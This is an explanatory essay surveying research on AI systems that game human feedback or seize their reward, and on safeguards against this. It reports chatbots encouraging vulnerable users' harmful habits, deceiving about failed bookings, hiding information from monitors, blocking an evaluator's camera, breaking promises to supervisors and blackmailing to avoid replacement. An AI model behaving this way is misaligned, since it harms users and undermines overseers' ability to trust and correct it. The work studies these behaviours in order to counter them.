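| Political questions | Agreement with the user's position | To agree strongly, even with extreme positions |

In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

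Before training, the chatbot behaved acceptably except for some of its advice on risky choices and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. This is implausible for the therapy-style chats, since many people would be grateful for advice to stop a harmful habit. The researchers therefore made most users reward good advice and only a few reward encouragement of the habit. The chatbot could see notes about each user, and the notes on these susceptible few implied that they were gullible or too dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while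 giving everyone else appropriate advice.

An example with invented approval rates shows why training can find such a small group. Suppose encouragement gets a thumbs up from 90% of susceptible users and 10% of the others, while good advice gets one from 30% of susceptible users and 70% of the others. Giving everyone good advice gets a thumbs up from 69.2% of users overall, and encouraging everyone gets one from 11.6%. Encouraging the susceptible 2% and advising the rest gets the highest rate, 70.4%. That is only 1.2 percentage points more than good advice for everyone, so the developer might not notice that the chatbot now treats its most vulnerable users very badly.

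With these rates, encouragement increases the chatbot's expected reward only when the user is more than 50% likely to be susceptible. If 2% of users are susceptible, the chatbot needs a clue that is at least 49 times as common among them as among the others. The clue can be arbitrary. In one variation, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use favorite color faster than it had learned to use the notes about gullibility.

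In another variation, the two groups opened their conversations identically, so only their later messages distinguished them. The chatbot gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. A chatbot that cannot reliably tell the two groups apart can therefore also harm people who would never have rewarded it for doing so.

Paid raters are harder to target in this way because a model usually has no information about the person who will grade its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But users tell a chatbot about themselves when they ask for help, and many chatbots keep notes from earlier conversations.

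### Safeguards that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm while still training on people's ratings. The first was to mix examples of safe behavior into every round of training, which made little difference even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

The second was to have another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the therapy-style chats and political questions, the filter caught most of the obvious harm, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking conversations, filtering could stop the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot then learned to discourage the booking instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to travel in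 such weather. The filter let much of this through, even though its instructions explicitly described hiding an error as deception.

Standard tests detected little of this behavior. After training, the chatbots often scored no worse than before on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. When only 2% of users in the therapy-style chats were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores but did not eliminate the behavior, so a developer who relied on the tests would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

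The researchers also had some trained models write out their reasoning before answering, which the models had not done during training. The models almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful aim openly. Written reasoning can misrepresent what produced an answer, so this doesn't settle what the models were doing, but searching the reasoning for hostile intentions would have turned up very few.

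Williams and colleagues call all this "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from tampering, because in most of their settings the chatbot exploits how a user already gives ratings without changing how they do so. The advice on risky choices is closer to tampering, since the chatbot gets its later ratings by first leading the user to act.

The main weakness of the experiments is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. In the booking conversations, the system failed every time, and users who took a risk always had a good experience. The results therefore show what training does if some people reward harmful answers, but not how often real people do so. The 2% result means that even a small share of such people can be enough. The models were also small and are now two years old. A stronger model might have firmer safety training, but it would also be better at telling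 users apart.

### How real users rated harmful conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They asked whether a conversation could lead someone to believe false things, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. They called this disempowerment potential. A Claude model classified the conversations so that no researcher had to read them. More than 95% of its classifications were within one level of a human rater's on a four-level scale.

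Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for Claude's potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, at roughly 1 in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were much riskier, with about 8% showing at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' theories that a conspiracy was following them, or wrote romantic messages that users sent unchanged. Users had usually asked for these responses and seldom objected.

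The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm got a thumbs up more often than average. Training that used those ratings as the reward would therefore tend to favor such conversations.

When there were signs in the conversation that the harm had actually happened, users who had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own gave a thumbs up less often than average. Some had sent a message Claude had drafted, regretted it and come back to complain. But users who had come to believe something false, and in some cases had acted on it, still gave a thumbs up more often than average.

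The contrast is partly to be expected, because the researchers used regret as one sign of harm to someone's actions or values, so those conversations were bound to include many unhappy users. People who have accepted a false belief don't know it is false and have nothing to regret. Their high ratings are therefore the more informative result. The living-room robot that hides the dirt is a similar case, because the evaluator approves as long as she doesn't find out.

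The ratings came only from people who chose to give them, and each applied to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it doesn't seem to arise merely because people give higher ratings in conversations about, say, relationships.

Developers often train a reward model on people's judgements instead of using raw ratings, and this may remove some of the bias. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among them. Choosing from more answers selects more strongly for what the reward model prefers, but it made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. So this reward model lacked the strong preference for disempowering answers that the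 thumbs data would suggest, but it didn't reliably select against them either. The prompts were artificial and the program that graded the answers was erratic, so the result is only a rough indication.

Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not separate changes in the models from changes in who was using Claude, what people were willing to discuss and who left a rating, so we can't conclude that training on ratings caused the increase. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has been declining across generations of its models.

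### When a click is the reward

Recommender systems, which choose the next video, post or product to show someone, had the same problem before chatbots did. Their reward is often a click. A system can earn more clicks by learning what a person already likes, as intended, but it might also earn more by changing her tastes or mood so that she clicks more often.

Suppose a woman clicks on 50% of gardening videos and 40% of angry political ones. Each political video she is shown makes her more interested in the next, raising her click rate on political videos by two percentage points, up to 80%. A system that counts only the next click should keep offering gardening videos. One that also counts later clicks should switch to political videos if it will show her more than 11, because the clicks it gains later will then outnumber those it loses at the start.

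The short-sighted system may also end up showing her political videos, because recommenders usually try something different from time to time to see whether it works. Six such trials with political videos accidentally change her tastes, raising her click rate for politics to 52%. The system then switches to politics because it now earns more.

Williams and colleagues cite Carroll and others (2022) and Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) as empirical demonstrations that recommender systems can acquire an incentive to influence people in harmful ways. Such an incentive does not show that a system has changed its users. A woman's viewing history could shift from gardening to politics in the same way whether the system changed her tastes, gradually detected an interest she already had, or adapted as her tastes changed for other reasons.

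A randomised experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would show one group recommendations chosen to get clicks and another group recommendations chosen by some other rule, then offer both groups the same videos. If the first group clicked on more of the political ones, the recommendations had probably made them more interested in politics.

One experiment also gives some reason to doubt that systems readily learn to change people in order to get better ratings later. When Williams and colleagues trained chatbots to consider up to ten steps of a conversation, harmful behavior did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so better methods might give a different result. For now, the better-supported danger is that a system exploits the preferences and weaknesses people already have, which it can do without planning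 beyond the next click or answer.

### Signs an auditor can measure

The clearest sign is that ratings rise while independent measures of quality stay the same. The measure has to be truly independent, which OpenAI's A/B test was not. Personal advice has no answer key, so the auditor can instead describe the same quarrel to the chatbot twice, once from each person's side. If it tells both people that they were entirely in the right, it is flattering at least one of them, and the auditor can detect this without judging the quarrel herself.

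She should also check whether the chatbot treats susceptible people differently, which an average can hide. If 2% of users are susceptible, she would have to read 149 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of including even one of them, and a single bad answer would be easy to dismiss. She can check more efficiently by submitting pairs of requests that differ only in what they reveal about the user. But the favorite-color experiment shows that she may not guess which clue matters, so she should also read the conversations that earned the most enthusiastic ratings and look for something the users have in common. These conversations have to come from training or actual use, since ordinary test questions may never contain the clue.

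Finally, she can ask people to rate the same conversation again a few weeks later. Suppose 80% of users approve of a chatbot's advice on the day they get it, and 60% still approve a month later. Some of that decline might happen with any chatbot, because advice often looks worse once people have tried it. But if approval of a plainer chatbot falls only from 70% to 68% over the same month, the first chatbot was probably winning approval that its advice didn't deserve. The auditor should contact a random sample of users, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never come back.

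A later rating won't reveal every kind of harm. The people in Anthropic's data who had adopted false beliefs were still pleased with the conversations, and they might be just as pleased a month later. To find these cases, the auditor would have to check whether the chatbot's claims were true.

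## Judging whether a trained system will act on the incentive

A chatbot can flatter someone by chance and get high ratings for it, but a robot is much less likely to take a record hostage by chance, and even less likely to invent hedonium. Everitt and Hutter's analysis doesn't depend on chance discovery because it describes an ideal agent, which already looks for whatever brings the most reward.

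A trained system will act on an incentive to threaten or drug someone only if it is able to and something leads it to try. It may foresee that a threat would raise its reward and make the threat for that reason, which requires it to care about reward. Or it may extend a habit that earlier rewards strengthened, which it could do without foreseeing the higher reward or caring about it.

Everitt and Hutter defend their use of an ideal agent by arguing that any intelligent agent has an incentive to become more like it. But they warn against drawing strong conclusions about practical agents from such results, because practical agents' neural networks learn less perfectly. Everitt and colleagues expect incentives to matter mainly for systems capable enough to exploit them. They leave open whether exploiting them requires advanced causal reasoning, since systems often become competent at a task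 before they understand it.

### Planning a threat or stumbling on one

Some agents plan by using a model of the world to predict where different actions would lead, then choosing the action with the best result. Others repeat what earned reward in similar situations. A planning robot could threaten the evaluator on its first day, because it could infer from what it knows about people that she would rather press thumbs up than lose a record. A robot that only repeats what worked would have to make a threat before it could learn that threats earn reward.

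The more a system is trained, the more likely it is to produce a threat by chance. If a chatbot threatens someone in one conversation in a million, there is only about a 12% chance of any threat in 128,000 training conversations. In ten million, it would make about ten threats, and training could reinforce any that earned a reward. Trial and error would almost never produce a new drug, because that takes a long series of correct steps and only the last one earns a reward.

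If a system makes a threat that never occurred in training, it must have either planned the threat or generalised from something it learned elsewhere. It might have been rewarded for pressing users to change their minds, or its pretraining text might have described blackmail. Anthropic now thinks its models' blackmail came from their pretraining text.

The distinction between planning and repeating rewarded behaviour is not always sharp. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that any agent able to generalise to goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. A capable assistant may therefore know what a threat would achieve even if its designers never built it to plan. But we can't infer from this result what the assistant uses that knowledge for.

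It also matters whether the system is still learning. *Two notions of a goal* points out that after deployment, an agent with a training cut-off only chooses actions, whereas one that keeps learning is also still shaped by feedback. If training has ended and no more reward arrives, a threat can't earn any. The system may still make threats out of habit, or because it wrongly believes that someone is scoring it.

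### Why an advanced agent might go after the reward itself

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent could reasonably conclude that the reward itself is what counts. Their agent must learn its goal from observation. A large reward is meant to show that something about the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that people were satisfied because the reward was sent. No observation can refute that conclusion, which would give the agent a reason to take control of its reward.

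The living-room robot could start with two hypotheses. Its goal may be a tidy room, with the reward indicating whether the room is tidy, or its goal may be the reward itself. Both fit what it observes during an ordinary day's work. To compare them, the robot presses the button itself while the room is a mess, and it receives a 1. This shows that the reward doesn't always indicate a tidy room. The robot could still believe that its goal is a tidy room and that rewards it gives itself don't count, but no observation can favor this over the other hypothesis, because the robot learns about its goal only through the reward.

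The robot may act without resolving its doubt about whether the reward or the room is what counts. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the reward is what counts. If it can seize the button without losing anything and go on tidying, it should, because it gains if the reward counts and is no worse off if the room does. If seizing the button means it can never tidy again, it should do so only if it thinks the chance that the reward counts is above about 69%.

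Cohen and colleagues say that their argument depends on a few assumptions. Applied to the living-room robot, it needs at least five things to be true:

- The robot considers the possibility that reward itself is the goal. This is plausible for a language model, which has read about rewards and how AI systems train on them.
- It plans ahead under uncertainty. Current agents can carry out long tasks, but this doesn't show that they plan for reward.
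- It treats reward as evidence about its goal and has no strong initial leaning towards the tidy room. This is the most doubtful condition, because training may simply give a system a lasting concern for tidy rooms.
- Finding out, or taking control, costs little. Pressing a button once may be cheap, but a failed threat could get the robot switched off.
- Some available action would secure the reward, and the robot can win against people who try to stop it.

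On the last condition, Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* says the paper assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a suboptimal one if winning is possible. It adds that an AI restricted to a few simple actions may have no way to intervene, while one with internet access has many. Having a person hand out the reward gives the agent more ways to win, but a designer can limit the agent's actions.

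In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and colleagues conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Their conclusion depends on all five conditions holding, and their critics disagree most with the third.

### Why a trained system might not care about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that a reward changes a system without necessarily becoming its goal. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot led to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot wasn't thinking about the button at the time, so the press doesn't strengthen any interest in the button.

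Suppose the robot later finds out what the button does. If it has come to care about clearing rubbish, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and that the rubbish would then pile up. So it has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks this is also why most people don't try to stimulate their brain's reward system directly, since doing so would make them lose interest in things they care about now.

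One objection is that training favors systems that get a lot of reward, so it should favor those that aim for it. Turner answers that training equally favors systems that aim for anything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favors agents that seek red objects as strongly as agents that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people mainly want other things.

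Mathematical proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best way to get reward don't settle whether a trained system will act on the incentive either. Turner points out that they apply only if an agent explores thoroughly enough, which no real agent can do because trying everything would soon destroy it. He agrees that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, would seize its reward, but he doesn't think real training leads to anything like AIXI.

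Commenting on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favor the first approach over time. Lukas Finnveden added that this is especially plausible when reward always differs slightly from the intended task. For example, a system trained on human feedback could almost always do a little better by working out which action a person would rate most highly.

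This reply is especially strong when a person gives the reward. In Turner's red-object example, two aims always earn the same reward, but with a fallible evaluator, tidying and seeking approval earn different rewards every week. A robot that also hides dirt on days when it tidies badly gets more reward than one that only tidies, so training can reinforce the hiding. Training may still produce a robot that habitually hides dirt but has no general interest in approval, so the reply doesn't show that the robot would think of threatening anyone.

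Steve Byrnes partly defended Turner's position. He pointed out that other features of training can favor one kind of system even if another earns slightly more reward. A system that already cares about the task might also avoid trying things that would change what it cares about. But Byrnes would have claimed only that an agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward. Turner allowed that reward could become a secondary concern. He later specified that the essay was about model-free methods, which adjust a system's behavior directly without building a model for planning.

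Turner also acknowledged that he had not analysed systems that go through pretraining first, which is now a large gap. He asked why a robot early in training would think about reward any more than about the blue wall of the room it works in. But a language model has read about graders, test scores and reward before its reinforcement training begins. If it happens to think about what a grader wants and then earns a reward, training can strengthen that way of thinking by the process Turner describes.

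Even a system that doesn't care about reward could threaten its evaluator. Turner quotes Quintin Pope as saying that an AI would probably want to control the button to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. A robot whose goal is tidiness might threaten the evaluator to stop her from retraining it, much as Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

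### Whether models follow their graders

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on their beliefs about what earns reward from a grader, the automated process that scores their work. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of programming and users preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. If each copy adopted the style that the grader rewarded in its own documents, its beliefs about the grader were probably the cause.

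The researchers made the grader's preferences conflict with users' because models in earlier trials had treated all the groups' preferences as the same. They also left AI models that followed the grader out of the documents, so that the copies couldn't just imitate them. To check the method, they trained other models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

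They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. As the run went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferred programming style. Its behavior changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other groups.

A further test gave the model a choice between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The documents set the grader's preference against that of OpenAI's leadership. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

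| Version of the model | Documents said the grader rewards completing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise in nearly 87% of cases before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards task completion didn't make it less honest. It became much more honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty, which suggests that its honesty depended on what it thought would be rewarded.

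These results are hard to explain if training taught the model only separate habits, because the two copies behaved differently even though nobody had rewarded either one for following the preferences in the documents. Training may instead have reinforced a general habit of working out what the grader wants and doing it. Turner's theory allows for that, but for an evaluator, a system with this habit is much the same as one that cares about reward.

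The experiments don't show that the model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, meaning one that would give up the task for reward alone. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pursues approval only to protect some other aim. They can't rule out that some difference between the documents influenced the results, and they make claims only about behavior in the kinds of situation they tested. The grader was a program, and a model that follows the grader might treat a person differently.

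### Whether learned cheating spreads

A system that won't plan a threat to get reward might still make one by generalising from smaller misconduct. Højmark and colleagues found that training gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to cheat on tests also made it follow graders more in other ways. The average shift in its behavior towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. They also cite MacDiarmid and others (2025), who found that training models on open reward hacking increased misaligned behavior in situations unlike those in training.

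In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether teaching a model good character first would prevent this. They trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for breaking those rules.

In one experiment, models could earn reward by cheating on programming tasks. On new tasks that could be passed only by cheating, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%, and the models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat. But the models trained on the constitution still cheated less than the original on a different kind of task, such as writing a thank-you note for a grader that counted words like "grateful".

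In another experiment, the researchers rewarded answers to harmful requests disguised as maths problems. After 60 rounds of training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. The models trained on the constitution had reached 60% by then, but they caught up after another 60 rounds. Before 92% of their harmful answers, these models reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The original model did so before 34% of its own.

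Some of the harm spread to requests disguised as computer code, but hardly any spread to undisguised ones. This is weak evidence that misconduct stays contained, because the training also punished harmful answers to undisguised requests, which an ordinary training run might not do. Good behavior didn't spread reliably either. Even before the researchers rewarded any rule-breaking, two of the three versions trained on a constitution took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model on tests from the same family as Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

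These studies make it plausible that a system that learns to cheat a program could also misbehave in other ways, but how far the misconduct spreads seems to depend heavily on the rest of the training. The rewards in these experiments came from programs and AI judges, so we can only guess whether a system that cheats a grader would also threaten a person.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents seemed to have aimed mainly to learn how their scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That would be expected of agents that seek reward, but also of agents whose training had reinforced probing scorers.

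### Results that would separate the two views

Turner's definition suggests a direct test, in which the robot chooses between two rooms. In the first, which is messy, it can press its own reward button. In the second, it can tidy up, but its reward receiver is unplugged. If it reliably chooses the button in many different settings, without having practised that choice, reward has become its goal. If it tidies the second room with no prospect of reward, it cares about tidiness or has a strong habit of tidying.

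To test for threats, researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues. They would train one copy of a model on documents saying that evaluators usually give in to threats, and another on documents saying that evaluators never do. Both sets would say that developers and users strongly object to threats. A copy that seeks reward should threaten people more often if it believes that threats work. If the first copy made threats in 9% of 300 runs and the second in 3% of 300 runs, the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the rates were the same, the threats would more likely come from habit or from an aim unrelated to reward.

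An evaluator who has been giving in to the robot's threats could also commit to refusing them and make sure the robot knows. If the robot stops making threats before she has refused any, it was probably planning for reward.

Training records could help explain a past incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior. If the records show that a model earned reward for pressuring people, habit may be enough to explain a later threat. Investigators could check this by training a new copy without those episodes. If the copy still makes threats, they would have to look for the cause in planning, pretraining or some less obvious form of generalisation.

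A model that recognises any of these tests may behave well only because it has worked out what the testers want to see. Højmark and colleagues give an example of a model that sided with users because it believed that graders would reward this. A model that threatens someone during a test, by contrast, has at least shown that it is capable of doing so.

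## Removing what the agent gains by influencing the evaluator

A designer who can't tell whether a robot would act on an incentive to influence the evaluator can still try to remove that incentive. To do this, the designer looks at every path in the causal graph that leads from the robot's action, through the evaluator, to a reward that the robot counts, and cuts at least one arrow on each. The robot then gains nothing by influencing the evaluator, who can keep pressing the button.

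### A horizon shorter than the scheme

Suppose the robot needs three days to obtain hedonium and earns no reward during that time. Afterwards it earns 0.98 a day, compared with 0.68 for honest work. Over nine days, it would earn 6.12 from honest work and 5.88 from using the drug. Over ten days, it would earn 6.80 from honest work and 6.86 from using the drug. Honest work therefore earns more only if the robot's horizon is nine days or shorter.

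The nine-day limit cuts the arrows from the evaluator's later rewards to the total that the robot maximises. It doesn't protect her or make the drug harder to get. The designer has to make the limit short enough to rule out the fastest scheme available, which may be one that nobody has thought of. If the drug takes d days to obtain, using it increases the robot's total reward once the horizon is longer than 0.98d/(0.98 − 0.68), or about 3.3d. If a supplier could deliver the drug in two days, it would bring a reward of 6.86 over nine days, and the limit would fail.

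A head start has the same effect. Suppose the robot runs an errand that happens to complete one of the three days' work. Only two days of work remain, so the robot now gains by finishing the job, even though it would not have gained by starting from scratch. Dividing time into separate nine-day episodes doesn't prevent this if the half-made drug is still in the cupboard when the next episode begins.

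The limit also rules out honest projects. Suppose the robot could spend four unrewarded days building shelves, and would then tidy the room successfully every day, for an average reward of 0.95 a day. Building the shelves increases its total reward only over more than 14 days, so a robot with a nine-day horizon never builds them. No limit removes the gain from a trick that works the same day, such as flattery or a threat to break a record this evening.

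### Locking the evaluator in with the agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a short horizon with a sealed room. The agent runs on a computer inside the room and can only print text on a screen. The evaluator sits in front of the screen, types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If she presses the button that opens the door, the computer first ends the episode and records a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit. The agent chooses its text to maximise reward in the current episode only.

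The agent can affect the outside world only after the evaluator has left. By then all the rewards it cares about are fixed, so nothing it causes outside can change them.

The agent has to learn this, though, and it could learn something else. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that is unsure whether its reward is the number the evaluator typed or the number stored in the computer's memory. Unless someone has tampered with the memory, both hypotheses predict the same rewards. But an agent that believed its reward was the stored number might trick the evaluator so that, after she left, she would start a process that changed that number.

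To prevent this, the design favors models of the world that need little memory to predict the rewards within an episode. A model that also keeps track of events outside should need more. The main safety theorem is about the probability that, from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a model in which its effects on the outside world make no difference to the current episode's rewards. This probability approaches 1 as the designer makes the penalty on memory more severe. Another theorem is that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for some episodes and does so less and less often. The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), explains that asking a mentor spares the agent from exploring by itself, which could be dangerous.

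These results depend on strong assumptions. No information may leave the room during an episode, and nobody may have tampered with the computer. The agent's initial hypotheses must include the true description of the world, so it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, which no real computer could do. The safety theorem further assumes that any sufficiently accurate model of the unwanted kind needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues looked for support for this on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning agents, where the better performers used more memory in larger environments. They present this as a proof of concept, but it is indirect evidence at best. For the period before the agent settles on a safe model, they have only an informal argument that it would learn very early that an open door means no more reward.

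Inside the room, the agent can still gain by persuading the evaluator. Cohen and colleagues accept that it has reason to give answers that convince her, and that these need to be correct only to the extent that she can tell the difference. They don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover the fault later and send in a better-informed team. That team might ask the agent for the best argument against its own proposal.

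They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten damage in the outside world unless the evaluator gives it a high reward. They answer that the agent can act outside only through her, so she can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. This works if she knows that the agent can't act outside without her. But the agent could claim that an earlier evaluator has already set the damage in motion, and she can't check that from inside the room.

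The rule about the door also gives the agent an incentive to talk the evaluator out of leaving before the time limit. If an episode has 60 steps and the agent averages a reward of 0.68 per step, it loses about 27 in reward if she leaves after 20 steps.

The design suits an agent that answers questions. For a household robot, the sealed room would have to be the living room, including the vinyl records.

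### Approving the step before seeing the result

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose whatever action the evaluator would rate most highly. Her rating already includes what she expects the action to lead to, so the agent doesn't need to add up later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a similar idea at Google DeepMind into a training method whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Each action a in a situation s earns

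r(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training strengthens or weakens the action on the strength of that sum alone, and nothing that the agent earns later flows back to it.

In ordinary training with a long horizon, ordering the ingredients for hedonium earns nothing on the first day, but the later rewards of 0.98 reinforce it. Under MONA, the order earns only the approval the evaluator gives it at the time. If she sees no use for the chemicals, she won't approve, even if she doesn't suspect a drug. She can see the use of shelves, so she approves of the first day's carpentry, and the robot learns the long project that a plain nine-day limit would have prevented.

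The robot won't learn a good plan if she can't see that it's good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Training with MONA would probably never have produced that move.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, using the same ratings for both. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program, and earned reward when the program passed those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. Ordinary training led to trivial tests, high rewards, and programs that did badly on better tests the researchers had withheld. MONA led to lower rewards and better programs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the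 model to act as a bad programmer, which they believe affected its learning in subtle ways.

In another environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, but cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers switched the nationalities. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and the switch did not affect its score.

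The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not be why it hid the information. In one run, they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information.

The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, most closely resembles blocking an evaluator's view. An agent on a grid gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. Agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often, and the agent trained with MONA didn't block it. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise there was a horizon at which it did well and never blocked the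 camera.

The ratings in these experiments came from programs and language models, not from people. Camera Dropbox also began with perfect approval, computed from the behavior the researchers wanted. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaces this perfect approval with trained classifiers to test whether MONA's guarantees hold when oversight is imperfect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists MONA among the methods for dealing with deception by AI agents.

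The evaluator has to give her approval without seeing what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues tested the alternative in the loan task by letting a frozen model make the decision from each summary and using the result to rate the summary. The summaries again hid nationality in their tone, because the tone still swayed the frozen model. An evaluator who rated the robot's morning plan by how the room looked that evening would restore the incentive in the same way.

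This is a real loss, because she could discover dirt behind the sofa by looking again later. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and others to reduce sycophancy by showing evaluators a simulation of an answer's consequences before they rate it. Farquhar and colleagues consider foresight safer for very capable systems, with another method for reducing sycophancy. An auditor can still inspect the room afterwards, as long as the findings don't affect the robot's reward. Choosing between several trained robots by their audit results would bring back some of the pressure.

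According to a theorem in *MONA*, an agent taking an action has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards, but it still has one to control the current situation, reward and approval. The agent can gain by making the evaluator think the action will turn out well, for instance by labelling the chemicals as cleaning products. A flattering answer or a threat can also earn its reward in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the evaluator can judge accurately.

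MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from this training. A model that learned from its pretraining text to blackmail people could still carry out a long plan. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the risks were still limited and the method could make a system less capable. They recommended better monitoring first.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

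A short horizon won't stop the agent from learning an action that corrupts the rating given for that same action. One solution would be for the agent to describe each action and wait for a rating before taking it. The evaluator would then still be sober when she rated a plan to drug her, but the agent could do almost nothing without her.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, found a way to get much the same effect without the waiting. At each step:

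1. The agent picks an action at random, according to its current tendencies, and carries it out.
2. It independently picks another action in the same way, called the query, and asks the evaluator about it.
3. She rates the query, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely in future, depending on the rating. The action that the agent carried out gets no rating.

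Suppose a robot either tidies or presses a key that adds 1 to whatever rating arrives, and does each half the time. The evaluator would rate tidying at 0.8 and pressing the key at 0.1. In ordinary training, tidying receives 0.8 and pressing the key receives 1.1, so the robot learns to press the key. With decoupled approval, the robot presses the key half the time, whichever action the evaluator is asked to rate. Both ratings rise by 0.5 on average, to 1.3 for tidying and 0.6 for pressing the key, so tidying keeps its lead of 0.7, the same as if the key had no effect on ratings.

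Uesato and colleagues prove this for a standard type of training called policy gradients. The expected change in the agent's tendencies is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k|s)],

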